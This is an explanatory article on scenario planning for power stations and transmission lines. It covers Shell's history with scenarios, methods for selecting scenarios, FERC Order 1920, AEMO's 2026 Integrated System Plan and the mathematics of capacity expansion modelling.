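# Scenario planning for long-lived energy and infrastructure investments

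## Why long-lived energy investments are planned with scenarios

Scenario planning is a way to make decisions when nobody can forecast the future with confidence. Planners describe several ways outside conditions might develop, then compare their options under each one. Electricity companies and grid operators use it for power stations, transmission lines and similar assets, which take years to build and then run for decades.

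Most of the difficulty comes from the long wait between decision and use. In *Incorporating Uncertainty into Electric Utility Long-Term Planning and Decision Making*, Hirst (1988) took as a typical case a 250-megawatt coal-fired power station started in 1991 and brought into service in 1999. Whoever approves it in 1991 has to predict electricity demand, coal prices and pollution law eight years ahead and, much more vaguely, for the decades after that. The company can slow or cancel the work if coal prices climb or demand stalls, but it cannot recover what it has already spent. Planners of transmission lines also have to guess at power stations that nobody has yet proposed, because a big line can take as long to build as a station, as Liu and Teytaud (2016) point out in *Scenario-based decision-making for power systems investment planning*.

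American utilities of the 1950s and 1960s planned with a single forecast each for demand, fuel prices and inflation. They used these to decide when and where to build the next station and which fuel it would burn. This worked reasonably well while conditions changed slowly. But in the fifteen years or so before Hirst wrote, construction costs rose dramatically, oil and gas prices jumped and later collapsed, and growth in demand slowed substantially. A station ordered in the early 1970s would have been through all these changes before it was halfway through its working life.

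Pierre Wack, an economist who headed scenario work at the oil company Shell from 1971 to 1981, thought better forecasting was a false remedy. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, conceded that forecasts are more often right than wrong, but argued that this makes them dangerous, because forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today. People come to trust their forecasts in stable years, and the forecasts then fail at turning points, when a whole strategy is at stake. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Giving a range does not necessarily help either. Wack reproduced a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand with upper and lower limits, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside them.

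Planners can also try attaching probabilities to the possible outcomes, which works for some quantities. Liu and Teytaud accept this for natural variation such as the weather, where long records exist. They class technology, geopolitics and carbon law as "somewhere between stochastic and adversarial", meaning that these depend partly on chance and partly on people with their own interests. In their example, India had imported enriched uranium from Russia since 2001, but Russia declined to supply more in 2004, and deliveries resumed only at the end of 2008. An Indian reactor planner could not have calculated the odds of that from past frequencies. Nor can planners calculate probabilities for future technology costs this way, because nobody has data on equipment that does not yet exist.

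Demand belongs in both classes, because its daily and seasonal swings have a long statistical record, but its growth over twenty years depends on industries that may barely exist when the planner starts work. In *Long-Term Electric System Planning Under Load Uncertainty*, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, traces current uncertainty about demand growth to data centres and electric transport. The assets themselves are also uncertain. In *Electric‐Utility Resource Planning and Decision‐Making*, Hirst and Schweitzer (1990) include the cost and construction time of new plant among the things a utility does not know.

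### Forecast, scenario, sensitivity and plan

A forecast estimates what will most likely happen, with or without a range. A scenario describes one way the uncertain conditions outside the planner's control could develop. Unlike a list of guesses, a scenario must be internally consistent. For example, if the economy stagnates in a scenario, electricity demand should not grow rapidly without a stated cause. Whoever writes a scenario must think it could happen, but need not think it likely.

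A plan is the set of investments the planner chooses, and their timing. Hirst separates plans from scenarios by asking what the utility can influence. Inflation, regional growth and fossil-fuel prices are largely outside its control, while construction schedules and maintenance costs are at least partly within it. He admits that this control is a matter of degree. For instance, the number of customers who join an energy-saving programme depends both on the customers and on how hard the utility promotes it.

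A sensitivity is a scenario rerun with one or a few assumptions changed, such as a higher gas price. In the 1980s, the Potomac Electric Power Company ran such tests on fuel prices, construction costs, demand, power-station breakdowns and other factors. Hirst treats sensitivity analysis and scenario analysis as near opposites. In sensitivity analysis, the utility settles on a plan and then varies the conditions to see how well the plan holds up, while in scenario analysis it describes several futures and then works out a suitable plan for each. Both methods remain standard. According to EPRI's *Considering Uncertainty in Long-Term Resource Planning*, most planning models still run on a fixed set of inputs, and planners account for uncertainty outside the model with scenarios, sensitivities or both.

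### From nuclear strategy to the oil market

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces scenario planning to American planning for thermonuclear war, for which there were no statistics. Its best-known practitioner was Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the American military. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and set up the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to companies. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) lists Shell among the institute's early clients.

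In 1965 Shell introduced a worldwide planning system that looked six years ahead, but managers soon found that too short for the lead times of oil projects. In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, took part in a Hudson Institute exercise that looked as far as the year 2000, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), Jenny Andersson's history drawn from the Shell scenario archives. The first oil-price scenarios reached senior executives by mid-1971, according to Harvard Business Review (2013).

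Wack admits that his early attempts at scenario planning went badly. At Shell's French company, he built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. They led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Four world scenarios followed in 1971. Each was consistent, and together they covered a wide range of futures, but Shell's top managers could not see how to use them. Wack's team then studied the interests of each oil producer. They calculated that Iran's reserves would start to run down within the decade under every scenario, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. The team now saw a price shock, previously one of four possibilities, as almost inevitable, with only its timing uncertain.

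In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled.

### How much of the Shell story is documented

The best-known argument for scenarios is the story of Shell's success with them. In a book marking forty years of the practice, Shell (2013) says decision makers were mentally prepared for the 1973 oil crisis because they had already imagined it. Art Kleiner, in a profile of Wack for the business magazine strategy+business, goes further, crediting the scenarios with advance warning of that crisis, the 1979 price shock, the oil-market collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

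The surviving papers show only that Shell foresaw the kind of event, with the wrong year and roughly half the price. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). In "Energy Crisis", the most extreme scenario in the January 1973 book, oil rose to $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson's own earlier guess had been $10 to $12, and by his account events bore it out. A further paper in May 1973 set out a single scenario of a threat to the industrialised world, described there as an extreme assumption. Turnbull found that in September 1972 Wack expected the break in supply around a meeting that OPEC, the producers' cartel, planned for 1975, so the embargo came about two years before his date. Other oil companies also warned governments of shortages, and a study at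 BP had predicted that OPEC would constrain supply.

The warning's effect on Shell's actions is harder to establish. Fosbrook calls a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's improved strategy or financial success "questionable" and cites former Shell insiders who regard the foresight of 1973 as an urban legend. He also shows how business journalists and publishers spread the story from the late 1980s on. Turnbull welcomes this skepticism but objects that Wack's own papers show real influence on the company. Much of the influence Turnbull documents was political, with Shell using the crisis scenario to press governments, particularly Britain's, to save energy.

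The investment most plainly linked to the early scenarios turned out badly. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981. Jefferson gives the scenarios more credit for restraining investment. In 1981, for example, he used one called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European refiners out of expanding. His account calls for some caution because he disagreed with Wack at the time and is partly defending his own forecasts, but the $6.15 figure comes from the 1973 book itself. The Shell case is fair evidence that scenarios can get an unwelcome future discussed before it arrives, but weak evidence that they led to better investments.

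### Utilities take up the method

Electric utilities adopted scenario planning because of their own mistakes, above all demand forecasts that proved too high in the 1970s. *Scenario Planning at Southern California Edison* (Mobasheri, Orren and Sioshansi, 1989) describes how the company reviewed two decades of its forecasts, judged its methods inadequate and based its next resource plan on scenarios.

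MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scenario Planning at Southern California Edison*, a teaching case based on their article, gives the figures. Edison's planners wrote 45 scenarios and cut them to twelve. In the lowest, an economic bust, the company needed 5,000 megawatts less than in its base forecast, and in the highest, a boom, it needed 5,000 megawatts more. The 10,000-megawatt gap is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The planners then asked what they could do in each case. They could bring 900 megawatts of idle plant back into service, buy up to 2,000 megawatts from other companies and gain 500 by managing customers' demand. Together these came to 3,400 megawatts, well short of what the boom would require, and the company looked for projects it could build quickly.

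According to Hirst, utilities typically compared the plans for the different scenarios, went ahead with whatever the plans had in common, and kept the rest flexible. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when the plans differ on something the company must decide now, such as whether to start on a large power station. To make that choice, the planner needs to know what each plan would cost if a future other than the one it was designed for came about.

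### The procedure in outline

Liu and Teytaud, two computer scientists, give a compact statement of what they take to be perhaps the most usual way of planning a power system under this kind of uncertainty:

1. Choose a small number M of scenarios, the ones that seem most realistic.
2. For each scenario, find the plan that would be best if that scenario were to happen.
3. Work out how each of these plans would fare in each of the scenarios, and inspect the resulting matrix.

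Write cᵢⱼ for the cost of plan i if scenario j comes about. The outcome matrix then has plans as rows, scenarios as columns and a cost in every cell. With four scenarios there are sixteen cells. Four of them come straight out of step 2, where each plan meets the scenario it was designed for, and the other twelve need separate calculations. The regret of a plan in a scenario is its cost there minus the cost of the best available plan in that scenario:

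rᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ − minₖ cₖⱼ

where k runs over all the available plans. (Liu and Teytaud count rewards instead of costs, so the subtraction in their formula runs the other way.)

They label both the scenarios and the plans in this procedure "Handcrafted" in their comparison of methods, then propose an algorithm that searches a far larger matrix automatically. The label is fair because people make a judgement at every step, and each step can go wrong separately.

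The scenarios may leave out what actually happens, as Shell's did on price in January 1973. Hirst identified a different weakness in the plans from step 2. The model selects every investment using complete information about the future, which no real planner has. If step 2 alone supplies the rows, the matrix will also omit any plan that comes second or third in most futures but first in none, although one utility of the 1980s, the New England Electric System, deliberately looked for such plans. The cells can also mislead because they usually hold the cost of carrying a plan through to the end, when in practice the owner of Hirst's coal station could stop building halfway.

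Even a flawless matrix of what each plan would cost in each scenario doesn't determine which plan to choose. Webster (2024) began *Managing Uncertainty with Intelligent Scenarios*, a talk to electricity planners, by asking them what question they wanted scenarios to answer. A planner who wants the lowest average cost and one who wants protection against the worst case can agree on every number in the matrix and still build different power stations.

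## Choosing a handful of scenarios

The procedure starts from a small number of scenarios, although the uncertain conditions can combine in an enormous number of ways. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which plans the grid for the country's eastern and southern states, describes its scenarios with 18 parameters, such as economic growth and the number of electric vehicles. If each parameter could take only three values, there would be about 387 million combinations, but AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) uses three scenarios.

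### Ranking the drivers

Most selection methods begin with a list of drivers, the outside conditions that could affect the decision. Planners and invited specialists score each driver on how much it matters and how uncertain it is. They drop the drivers that matter little. Those that matter but seem settled, such as the age of existing power stations, take the same value in every scenario. The drivers that are both important and uncertain vary between scenarios.

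A driver matters here only if it affects the choice between plans. A tax that added the same amount to the cost of every plan would leave every regret unchanged, so a planner could ignore it even if it were large. A fall in battery prices helps some plans more than others, so it belongs on the list.

The ranking depends on people knowing what they are unsure about. If they wrongly treat a driver as settled, it will have the same value in every scenario, and no later step can show that a plan depends on it. American utilities in the 1960s would probably have treated electricity demand as settled after years of steady growth.

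### Two axes, four scenarios

The quickest way to turn the ranked list into scenarios is to take the top two drivers, give each two extreme values and cross them in a grid, which produces four scenarios. Wack's four French scenarios at Shell came from a grid of this kind. National Grid, then the operator of Britain's electricity system, used one for its *Future Energy Scenarios* in 2018. One axis was the speed of decarbonisation and the other was how far energy supply moved from large power stations to local sources. The two fast scenarios were Community Renewables (local) and Two Degrees (central), and the two slow ones were Consumer Evolution (local) and Steady Progression (central).

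A two-by-two grid is easy to explain and remember, which accounts for much of its popularity. Its weakness is that it varies only two drivers systematically. Ten important drivers can be paired in 45 ways, and each pair produces a different set of four scenarios. Scenario writers still have to give the other eight drivers a value in each corner, and they usually pick whatever fits the story, so combinations that don't fit any of the stories never appear. The two axes can also be related. If they are economic growth and electricity demand, the two corners where one is high and the other is low will be hard to explain.

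### Tables of possible futures

Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, keeps all the drivers. Planners draw a table with one column for each driver and list that driver's possible states underneath. Each scenario combines one state from each column. Five drivers with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 scenarios.

Checking hundreds of scenarios individually is impractical, so planners look for pairs of states that cannot occur together. Five drivers with three states each produce 243 scenarios. The drivers form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of states, so planners make 90 checks. Each combination they rule out eliminates the 27 scenarios that contain it. Ten drivers with three states each would require 405 checks to screen 59,049 scenarios.

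The result is a list of every combination without a forbidden pair, which is often still far too long to use. Wrongly forbidding one pair removes a ninth of all the scenarios. Checking pairs also misses conflicts among three or more drivers. Any two of high demand, early closure of coal stations and slow construction of new plant can occur together, but all three could leave a region short of power.

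### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, proposed a way to weigh all the influences together in *Cross-Impact Balances* (2006). Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. The analyst then takes a complete scenario and adds up the scores that each state receives from the other drivers in that scenario. In symbols, if zᵢ is the state of driver i, the balance of state s of driver j is

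Bⱼ(s) = Σᵢ C(zᵢ → s), summed over every driver i except j

where C is the experts' score. The scenario is consistent if, for every driver, the state it assumes has a balance at least as high as any alternative.

The example below uses invented scores for three drivers with two states each: the economy is strong or weak, climate policy is strict or loose, and electricity demand is high or low. Strict policy raises electricity demand slightly because motorists and households switch from oil and gas, and a strong economy makes strict policy slightly easier to pass.

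| Influence of | on high demand | on low demand | on strict policy | on loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong economy | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Weak economy | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Strict policy | +1 | −1 | | |
| Loose policy | −1 | +1 | | |

A scenario with a weak economy, strict policy and high demand fails. High demand receives −2 from the economy and +1 from policy, a balance of −1, while low demand receives +2 and −1, a balance of +1. Switching to low demand fixes this, but the scenario still fails because a weak economy gives loose policy +1 and strict policy −1. Nothing in the table acts on the economy, so its two states tie and either is allowed. Only two of the eight possible scenarios pass: one with a strong economy, strict policy and high demand, and one with a weak economy, loose policy and low demand. A check of pairs might well have passed the original scenario, since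 each pair in it, such as a weak economy and strict policy, can coexist.

The method's main problem is that its results depend heavily on the scores. If the experts decided that the economy has no effect on climate policy and changed those four scores from plus or minus one to zero, strict and loose policy would tie and four scenarios would pass. One of them would combine a weak economy with strict policy, which is close to a scenario that AEMO uses. Ten drivers with three states would need 810 such scores, nearly all of them expert opinion. The test also favours futures whose parts reinforce one another, although a planner may face conditions that conflict for a decade.

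It can still expose gaps in a scenario set. Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler (2012) applied it to the emissions scenarios that the United Nations' climate panel published in 2000, and found that the panel had under-represented futures in which coal powered economic growth.

### Selecting for diversity

A planner may still have dozens of consistent scenarios and need only four. In *Systematic Exploration of Scenario Spaces*, Henrik Carlsen and colleagues (2016) warned that people tend to choose scenarios that are all close to business as usual, or to mix cautious and extreme ones arbitrarily. They proposed measuring how much the scenarios differ and having a computer find the most varied set. When they applied this method to the IPCC's storylines, they found that a more diverse set had been possible.

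The simplest measure counts the drivers on which two scenarios differ. In the three-driver example, strong-strict-high, strong-loose-low, weak-strict-low and weak-loose-high all differ from one another on exactly two drivers. But only strong-strict-high is consistent under the scores in the table. Planners therefore have to remove inconsistent scenarios before they look for variety, or the search will tend to pick combinations because they are odd.

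Simon Lord and colleagues (2016) addressed another weakness: the choice of scenarios depends on how people drew up the table. If planners split one driver into two closely related columns, it counts twice. Lord and colleagues' method searches for sets of scenarios that remain diverse when the analyst changes what counts as different. They used it with planners working on food security and environmental change. The method cannot add a driver that nobody listed. Scenarios can also differ on many drivers and still lead planners to build the same power station. In a second paper from 2016, Carlsen, Robert Lempert and others combined diversity with scenario discovery, which looks for the conditions in which a plan fails.

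### What "plausible" means, and why there are so few

All these methods rely on someone to decide what could happen. The *Draft 2025 IASR scenarios overview*, a guide for people commenting on AEMO's assumptions, sets four criteria for scenarios. They should be plausible, meaning that the future they describe "could come to pass", distinct enough to be worth having, useful for AEMO's planning, and internally consistent.

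The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, sets a narrower test. It requires scenarios that reasonably capture "probable future outcomes", according to *FERC Expands Planning Horizons*, a summary by the consultancy ScottMadden. An oil planner in 1972 could have defended an Arab embargo as something that could come to pass, but would have struggled to call it probable. The American wording protects consumers from paying for lines justified by far-fetched futures, but also makes it easier to leave out unwelcome surprises.

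In practice, consultation often determines which scenarios count as plausible. AEMO's 2024 plan included a scenario called Green Energy Exports, in which Australia built a large hydrogen export industry. AEMO dropped the scenario from the 2026 set after consultation showed that its assumptions about hydrogen and energy exports were too optimistic.

Scenario sets usually have three to five members, partly because each scenario adds modelling work. In the 2026 plan, AEMO tested hundreds of combinations of projects to find the cheapest plan for each scenario, then evaluated 34 candidate plans under all three. A fourth scenario would need another search and at least 34 more evaluations. Small sets are also easier for readers, since few people can keep ten futures in mind while arguing about a transmission line. Readers tend to see two scenarios as a good future and a bad one, and to treat the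 middle one of three as the forecast. These practical reasons don't show that four scenarios are enough to cover what might happen.

### Britain's pathways

Britain has moved away from the grid of four scenarios. In 2024 its system operator replaced them with three pathways that reach the legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 and a fourth case that misses it. In Electric Engagement, households and industry switch mainly to electricity. In Hydrogen Evolution, hydrogen has a large role in industry and some heating, and Holistic Transition combines the two approaches. The publicly owned National Energy System Operator took over the work later in 2024. In 2025 it kept the three pathways and named the fourth case Falling Behind.

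The operator now treats the pathways as routes to a goal, whereas the older scenarios described what might happen, whether or not anyone wanted it. British planning is also moving towards a single near-term pathway that later splits into several. In the regional plans that the regulator Ofgem has asked the operator to prepare, the single pathway covers roughly the first ten years. This gives network companies one set of numbers to build to. But every long-term future then shares the same first decade, so planners can't use the pathways to test whether a line due for approval now would still be justified if demand grew more slowly than expected in those years.

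### FERC Order 1920

In May 2024, FERC issued Order 1920, which made scenario planning for large transmission lines a legal requirement in the United States. Planning regions previously set their own horizons. According to a law firm's alert on JD Supra, California planned ten years ahead, New York ten or less, and PJM, the largest regional grid, fifteen.

Planners must now use at least three scenarios that look at least 20 years ahead, and review them at least every five years, according to a briefing from the national laboratory NREL. Within three years of the start of each planning cycle, they must decide whether to select any of the lines they have studied. They must also run each scenario with at least one sensitivity for severe operating conditions, such as a long outage caused by extreme weather. Each scenario must be plausible, and the set must be diverse. The industry association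 Advanced Energy United explains that this is meant to prevent sets that are too conservative, too speculative or too alike. According to ScottMadden, planners must be able to show FERC different transmission facilities or different benefits in each scenario. This is a better test of diversity than counting drivers, because scenarios with different drivers but the same facilities and benefits would not qualify.

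Every scenario must take account of seven groups of factors:

1. laws and regulations that affect the mix of power sources and demand;
2. laws and regulations on decarbonisation and electrification;
3. utilities' resource plans that states have approved;
4. trends in fuel prices and in the cost and performance of technology;
5. retirements of power stations;
6. requests to connect new generators, and withdrawals of those requests;
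7. commitments by companies and policy goals that are not legally binding.

Planners are not allowed to discount the first three, but they have some discretion over how much weight to give the other four. They can therefore assume in a scenario that a company will abandon its clean-energy pledge, but not that a state will fail to enforce its own law.

FERC has revised the order twice, most recently as Order 1920-B in April 2025. Regions' compliance proposals were due by 11 June 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, although FERC gave several regions longer. In *Appalachian Voices v. FERC*, a case before the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, some challengers want the rule struck down or narrowed, while others argue that it does not go far enough. Twelve state attorneys general asked the court in February 2026 to uphold it, according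 to Bloomberg Law's *A Dozen Attorneys General Back FERC Transmission Planning Order* (2026). The Harvard tracker lists 15 September 2026 as the date of oral argument. The rule stays in force unless the judges set it aside, but because it allows three years for each selection, it will take time to affect what gets built.

### Australia's three scenarios

AEMO published its final 2026 plan on 25 June 2026. In Step Change, the central scenario, Australia cuts emissions at a pace consistent with keeping global warming below 2°C, and households invest heavily in solar panels and batteries. In Slower Growth, a weaker economy and supply-chain problems hold back investment, and some large industrial users close. Accelerated Transition assumes faster economic growth and technical progress, with emissions cuts consistent with 1.5°C. A panel of stakeholders gave Step Change a weight of 46% and the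 other two 27% each.

AEMO gives these values for 2050, except for warming, which is the global rise by 2100:

| | Slower Growth | Step Change | Accelerated Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy (A$ trillion) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Rooftop and other small-scale solar (GW) | 53 | 87 | 108 |
| Consumers' batteries (GW) | 12 | 35 | 60 |
| Electric vehicles (million) | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| Extra demand from electrification (TWh) | 88 | 117 | 150 |
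| Global warming (°C) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The range is wide, with five times as much battery capacity in the last column as in the first. But all six rows move together, from a slow transition on the left to a fast one on the right. Some of this is ordinary consistency, since a richer country can buy more electric cars. But electric cars and heating could presumably boom while household batteries remain scarce, and that might strain the grid more than any of the three scenarios. A search for diversity would probably have picked a combination like this. AEMO covers part of the gap with six sensitivities, including higher demand from data centres and different levels of energy efficiency.

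### Every Australian scenario meets the targets

All three scenarios also assume that Australian governments meet all their energy and climate targets on time, including 82% renewable electricity by 2030 and net zero emissions by 2050. All 34 candidate plans were designed to meet these targets too.

When AEMO produced the first Integrated System Plan in 2018, no rule specified how it should include government policy, although it did model existing renewable energy targets, according to the Grattan Institute's *How to reform the Integrated System Plan to guide the energy transition* (2026). PV Tech's *AEMO releases report outlining five scenarios for Australia’s energy future* describes a later set of scenarios that included Slow Change, in which Australia made no coordinated effort to cut emissions. In 2023, governments added meeting emissions targets to the electricity system's legal objective,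 alongside price, reliability and safety. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, keeps the official list of targets. Ministers tell the AEMC what to add or remove, and AEMO must include every target on the list.

In October 2024 the Centre for Independent Studies, a free-market think tank in Sydney, asked AEMC to change the rules. It wanted AEMO to model a baseline scenario without government energy or climate policies, and further scenarios in which policies changed in plausible ways. It also asked AEMO to count more kinds of cost and to publish the cost of each policy. AEMC refused the whole request on 9 July 2026 and set out both sides' arguments in *Clarifying the treatment of jurisdictional policies and system costs in the ISP* (2026).

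The think tank worried mainly that consumers would pay for too many transmission lines, or pay for them too early, if wind and solar farms arrived later than the targets assume. It thought Australia would most likely miss the 82% target, yet AEMO assumed in every scenario that the target would be met and tested a miss only in a sensitivity analysis. It also argued that the law only requires AEMO to "consider" the targets, and ranks no part of the objective above another. The think tank suggested that if AEMO did not want to judge which targets were realistic, it could use five mechanical scenarios: no targets, or all targets met on time, two years early, two years late or ten years late.

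AEMC replied that elected governments set policy, and that a market body should not decide which of their promises to believe. Ministers can take a target off the list if they no longer want the grid built for it. AEMC also argued that scenarios of future policy changes would have no natural limit, and that delaying every target by the same number of years would be arbitrary. It thought a future without any climate policy very unlikely, and feared that governments would plan their own lines if the national plan did not serve their targets. Most of the eight submissions on its draft decision agreed with it, and only those from the think tank and one private individual opposed it.

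AEMC argued that building lines late costs more than building them early, because new generators cannot connect and wholesale prices rise. It cited an analysis of eleven major transmission projects that were running two years late on average. AEMO had also tested a sensitivity in which generators, storage and lines all arrived late and the 2030 renewables target was missed. The planned lines became more valuable in that case. This is good evidence against the think tank's fear of early building, but it concerns slow construction. If a government abandoned its target, a line might permanently have fewer generators to serve.

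AEMC also conceded that targets nobody expects to meet can distort the modelling, because the model has to assume unrealistic rates of construction as the deadline approaches. Victoria's auditor-general reported in December 2025 that the state would miss its 2032 target of 2 gigawatts of offshore wind, yet the target remains a fixed condition in all three scenarios. AEMC's remedy is for AEMO to run more sensitivity analyses and show the results to ministers, who can then revise the list of targets.

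In AEMO's method, each scenario produces its own cheapest plan, and the candidate plans are variations on those. A sensitivity only recalculates the costs of plans already in the matrix, so it cannot introduce one designed for late or missed targets. AEMC acknowledged that scenarios without the targets could bring cheaper plans into consideration, but it objected to them for that reason, since AEMO might then choose a plan that fell short of the law's objective. A planner can avoid this problem by adding a scenario in which targets slip, giving it a weight, and still considering only plans that would meet the targets if all went well. This would add a scenario to the matrix but no new plans, and the ranking would take into account the possibility of missing the targets. Someone would still have to choose how long the delay lasts, which AEMC also objected to, but AEMO already makes choices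 of that kind when it designs a sensitivity.

American planners have more freedom on this point. According to a memorandum from ISO New England, the region's grid operator, they may add scenarios beyond the required three. They may also compare the transmission lines a region needs with those it would need without state policies, to help decide who pays. The question may come up again in Australia in AEMC's *ISP Review* (2026), a wider study of the planning framework that has to finish by 1 July 2027.

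## Finding the best plan for each scenario

A scenario sets values for fuel prices, demand, technology costs and policy targets in each of the next twenty or thirty years. Planners enter these into a capacity expansion model, a computer program that finds the cheapest investments that meet demand under those assumptions. The result is a single plan that lists which power stations, storage and lines to build, where and when to build them, and which old stations to close.

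### Investment and operation together

The calculation has two sets of unknowns: how much plant of each type to have in each year, and how much each type should produce in each hour. In simplified form, the problem is to

minimise Σₜ (Iₜ + Oₜ) / (1 + d)ᵗ

Here Iₜ is the cost of investment in year t, Oₜ is the cost of operation (mainly fuel and maintenance), and d is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. Within each year, the plan must satisfy these conditions:

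1. Σₚ gₚₕ = Dₕ for every hour h. Output g, added up over all power sources p, equals demand D.
2. gₚₕ ≤ fₚₕ Kₚ for every source and hour. No source produces more than its capacity K times the fraction f available in that hour, which for a solar farm is zero at night.
3. Σₚ Σₕ eₚ gₚₕ ≤ E. Total emissions, at e tonnes per megawatt-hour, stay within the policy limit E.

Working models add many more conditions, such as limits on how much each line can carry. *Modelling the Nordic power system expansion with PyPSA-Eur* (2026), for instance, limits onshore wind to 6.2 megawatts per square kilometre. AEMO's *ISP Methodology* (2025) requires enough supply to meet Australia's reliability standard and puts a price on any power cuts that remain.

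An invented example shows how investment and operating costs trade off. Suppose a megawatt of coal plant costs $300,000 a year to own and $20 per megawatt-hour to run, while a megawatt of gas plant costs $100,000 a year to own and $70 per megawatt-hour to run. Coal costs $200,000 more to own but saves $50 on every megawatt-hour, so it is cheaper if it runs more than 4,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. The cheapest plan uses coal to meet demand that is present for more than 4,000 hours a year and gas to meet the peaks. Under a tight emissions limit, the plan would replace some of the coal with gas at a higher cost.

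The discount rate affects this trade-off because investment comes first and fuel bills come later. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies that model national or larger energy systems, illustrates the effect with a cost of €1,000 in 2050. Discounted to 2010, that cost is €671 at a rate of 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%. A high rate favours plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run, and the review notes that it often delays low-carbon technologies.

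A realistic problem with twenty technologies in ten regions over 25 years has 5,000 capacity figures and almost 44 million hourly outputs to calculate. One run of AEMO's model can take days, and each national plan needs thousands of runs, so AEMO simplifies the problem. It uses a first model to decide matters with long-term effects, such as when coal stations close. This model optimises the whole period to 2050 at once, using a coarse representation of demand and weather. A second model then works through shorter periods in turn and represents every day in more detail. To keep the equations linear, the first model allows fractions of a transmission line to be built. AEMO's planners use those fractions as a first indication of which lines are worth building, then test combinations of actual projects in the second model.

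### Turning a purchase into annual payments

A power station finished in 2045 may run until 2070, but AEMO's calculation stops in 2050. If the model charged the full price in the year of construction, it would count the station's whole cost but only five years of its output. Towards the end of the period, it would favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build, over wind farms or dams. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues call such distortions end effects.

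The usual remedy is to convert the purchase price into equal annual payments, like those on a mortgage, and count only the payments that fall within the period. The annual payment is

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where C is the capital cost, n is the asset's economic life in years and r is the cost of capital, the average return that lenders and shareholders require. In AEMO's example, a generator costs $100 million, its economic life is 25 years and the cost of capital is 5%. The formula gives $7.1 million a year. Over 25 years the payments add up to about $177 million, and the extra $77 million is the investors' return.

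If the generator started up five years before the end of the period, the model would count about $35 million of its $100 million cost. The payments are sensitive to r. At 8%, the same generator would cost $9.4 million a year, almost a third more.

Annual payments reduce end effects but don't remove them. AEMO's method assumes that an asset's costs and benefits after the final year cancel out. This undervalues a transmission line whose main benefits come after 2050 and overvalues one that will have few customers by then. The total of about A$106 billion that AEMO (2026) gives for annualised capital investment to 2050 in its central scenario also leaves out payments still due after that year.

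### Perfect foresight

The sum in the first formula covers all years, so the cheapest plan depends on everything in the scenario, including events decades away. Modellers call this assumption perfect foresight. If demand stalls in 1995 in the scenario, for example, the cheapest plan leaves out Hirst's coal station, which the utility had to start building in 1991. A real utility would not have learned of the stall until four years into construction.

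Of the 308 single-model studies in the review by Ruiz Manuel and colleagues, 71% assume perfect foresight. Another 11% use myopic models, which optimise one period at a time without accounting for later periods. This is closer to how people experience the future, but it leaves out things planners know in advance, such as a legal deadline for closing coal stations. The resulting plan can include many power stations that soon have to close.

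Perfect foresight also encourages waiting. If batteries become much cheaper in 2035 in a scenario, the best plan tends to delay buying them until then. In reality, prices fall partly because people buy the equipment and manufacturers learn from making it. Only 5% of the studies model that link.

The first step of AEMO's method finds the lowest-cost plan for each scenario by assuming that investors have perfect foresight. AEMO says this assumption is unreasonable, but the resulting cost is the lowest anyone could achieve in that scenario, which makes it a natural baseline for measuring regret. The plan is a much poorer guide to what to build. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, worked out such plans for an industrial energy system in Germany under different energy and carbon prices. A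 plan designed for one set of prices could cost up to 30.9% more than the minimum under another, while a plan optimised over all the scenarios at once never cost more than 2.2% above the minimum.

### AEMO's first two steps

AEMO's method document works through an invented example with four scenarios, A to D, and four transmission projects. Project 4 is a smaller version of Project 3. In the first step, AEMO simulates combinations of projects and dates under each scenario, potentially hundreds of them, and keeps the cheapest:

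| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 2029–30 | 2030–31 | 2035–36 | – | 212 |
| Scenario B | 2029–30 | 2030–31 | 2032–33 | – | 535 |
| Scenario C | 2029–30 | – | 2032–33 | – | 111 |
| Scenario D | 2029–30 | 2030–31 | – | 2033–34 | 141 |

The totals cannot be used to rank the four plans because each was calculated under different conditions. The plan for Scenario B may cost $535 million because running a power system is expensive in that scenario.

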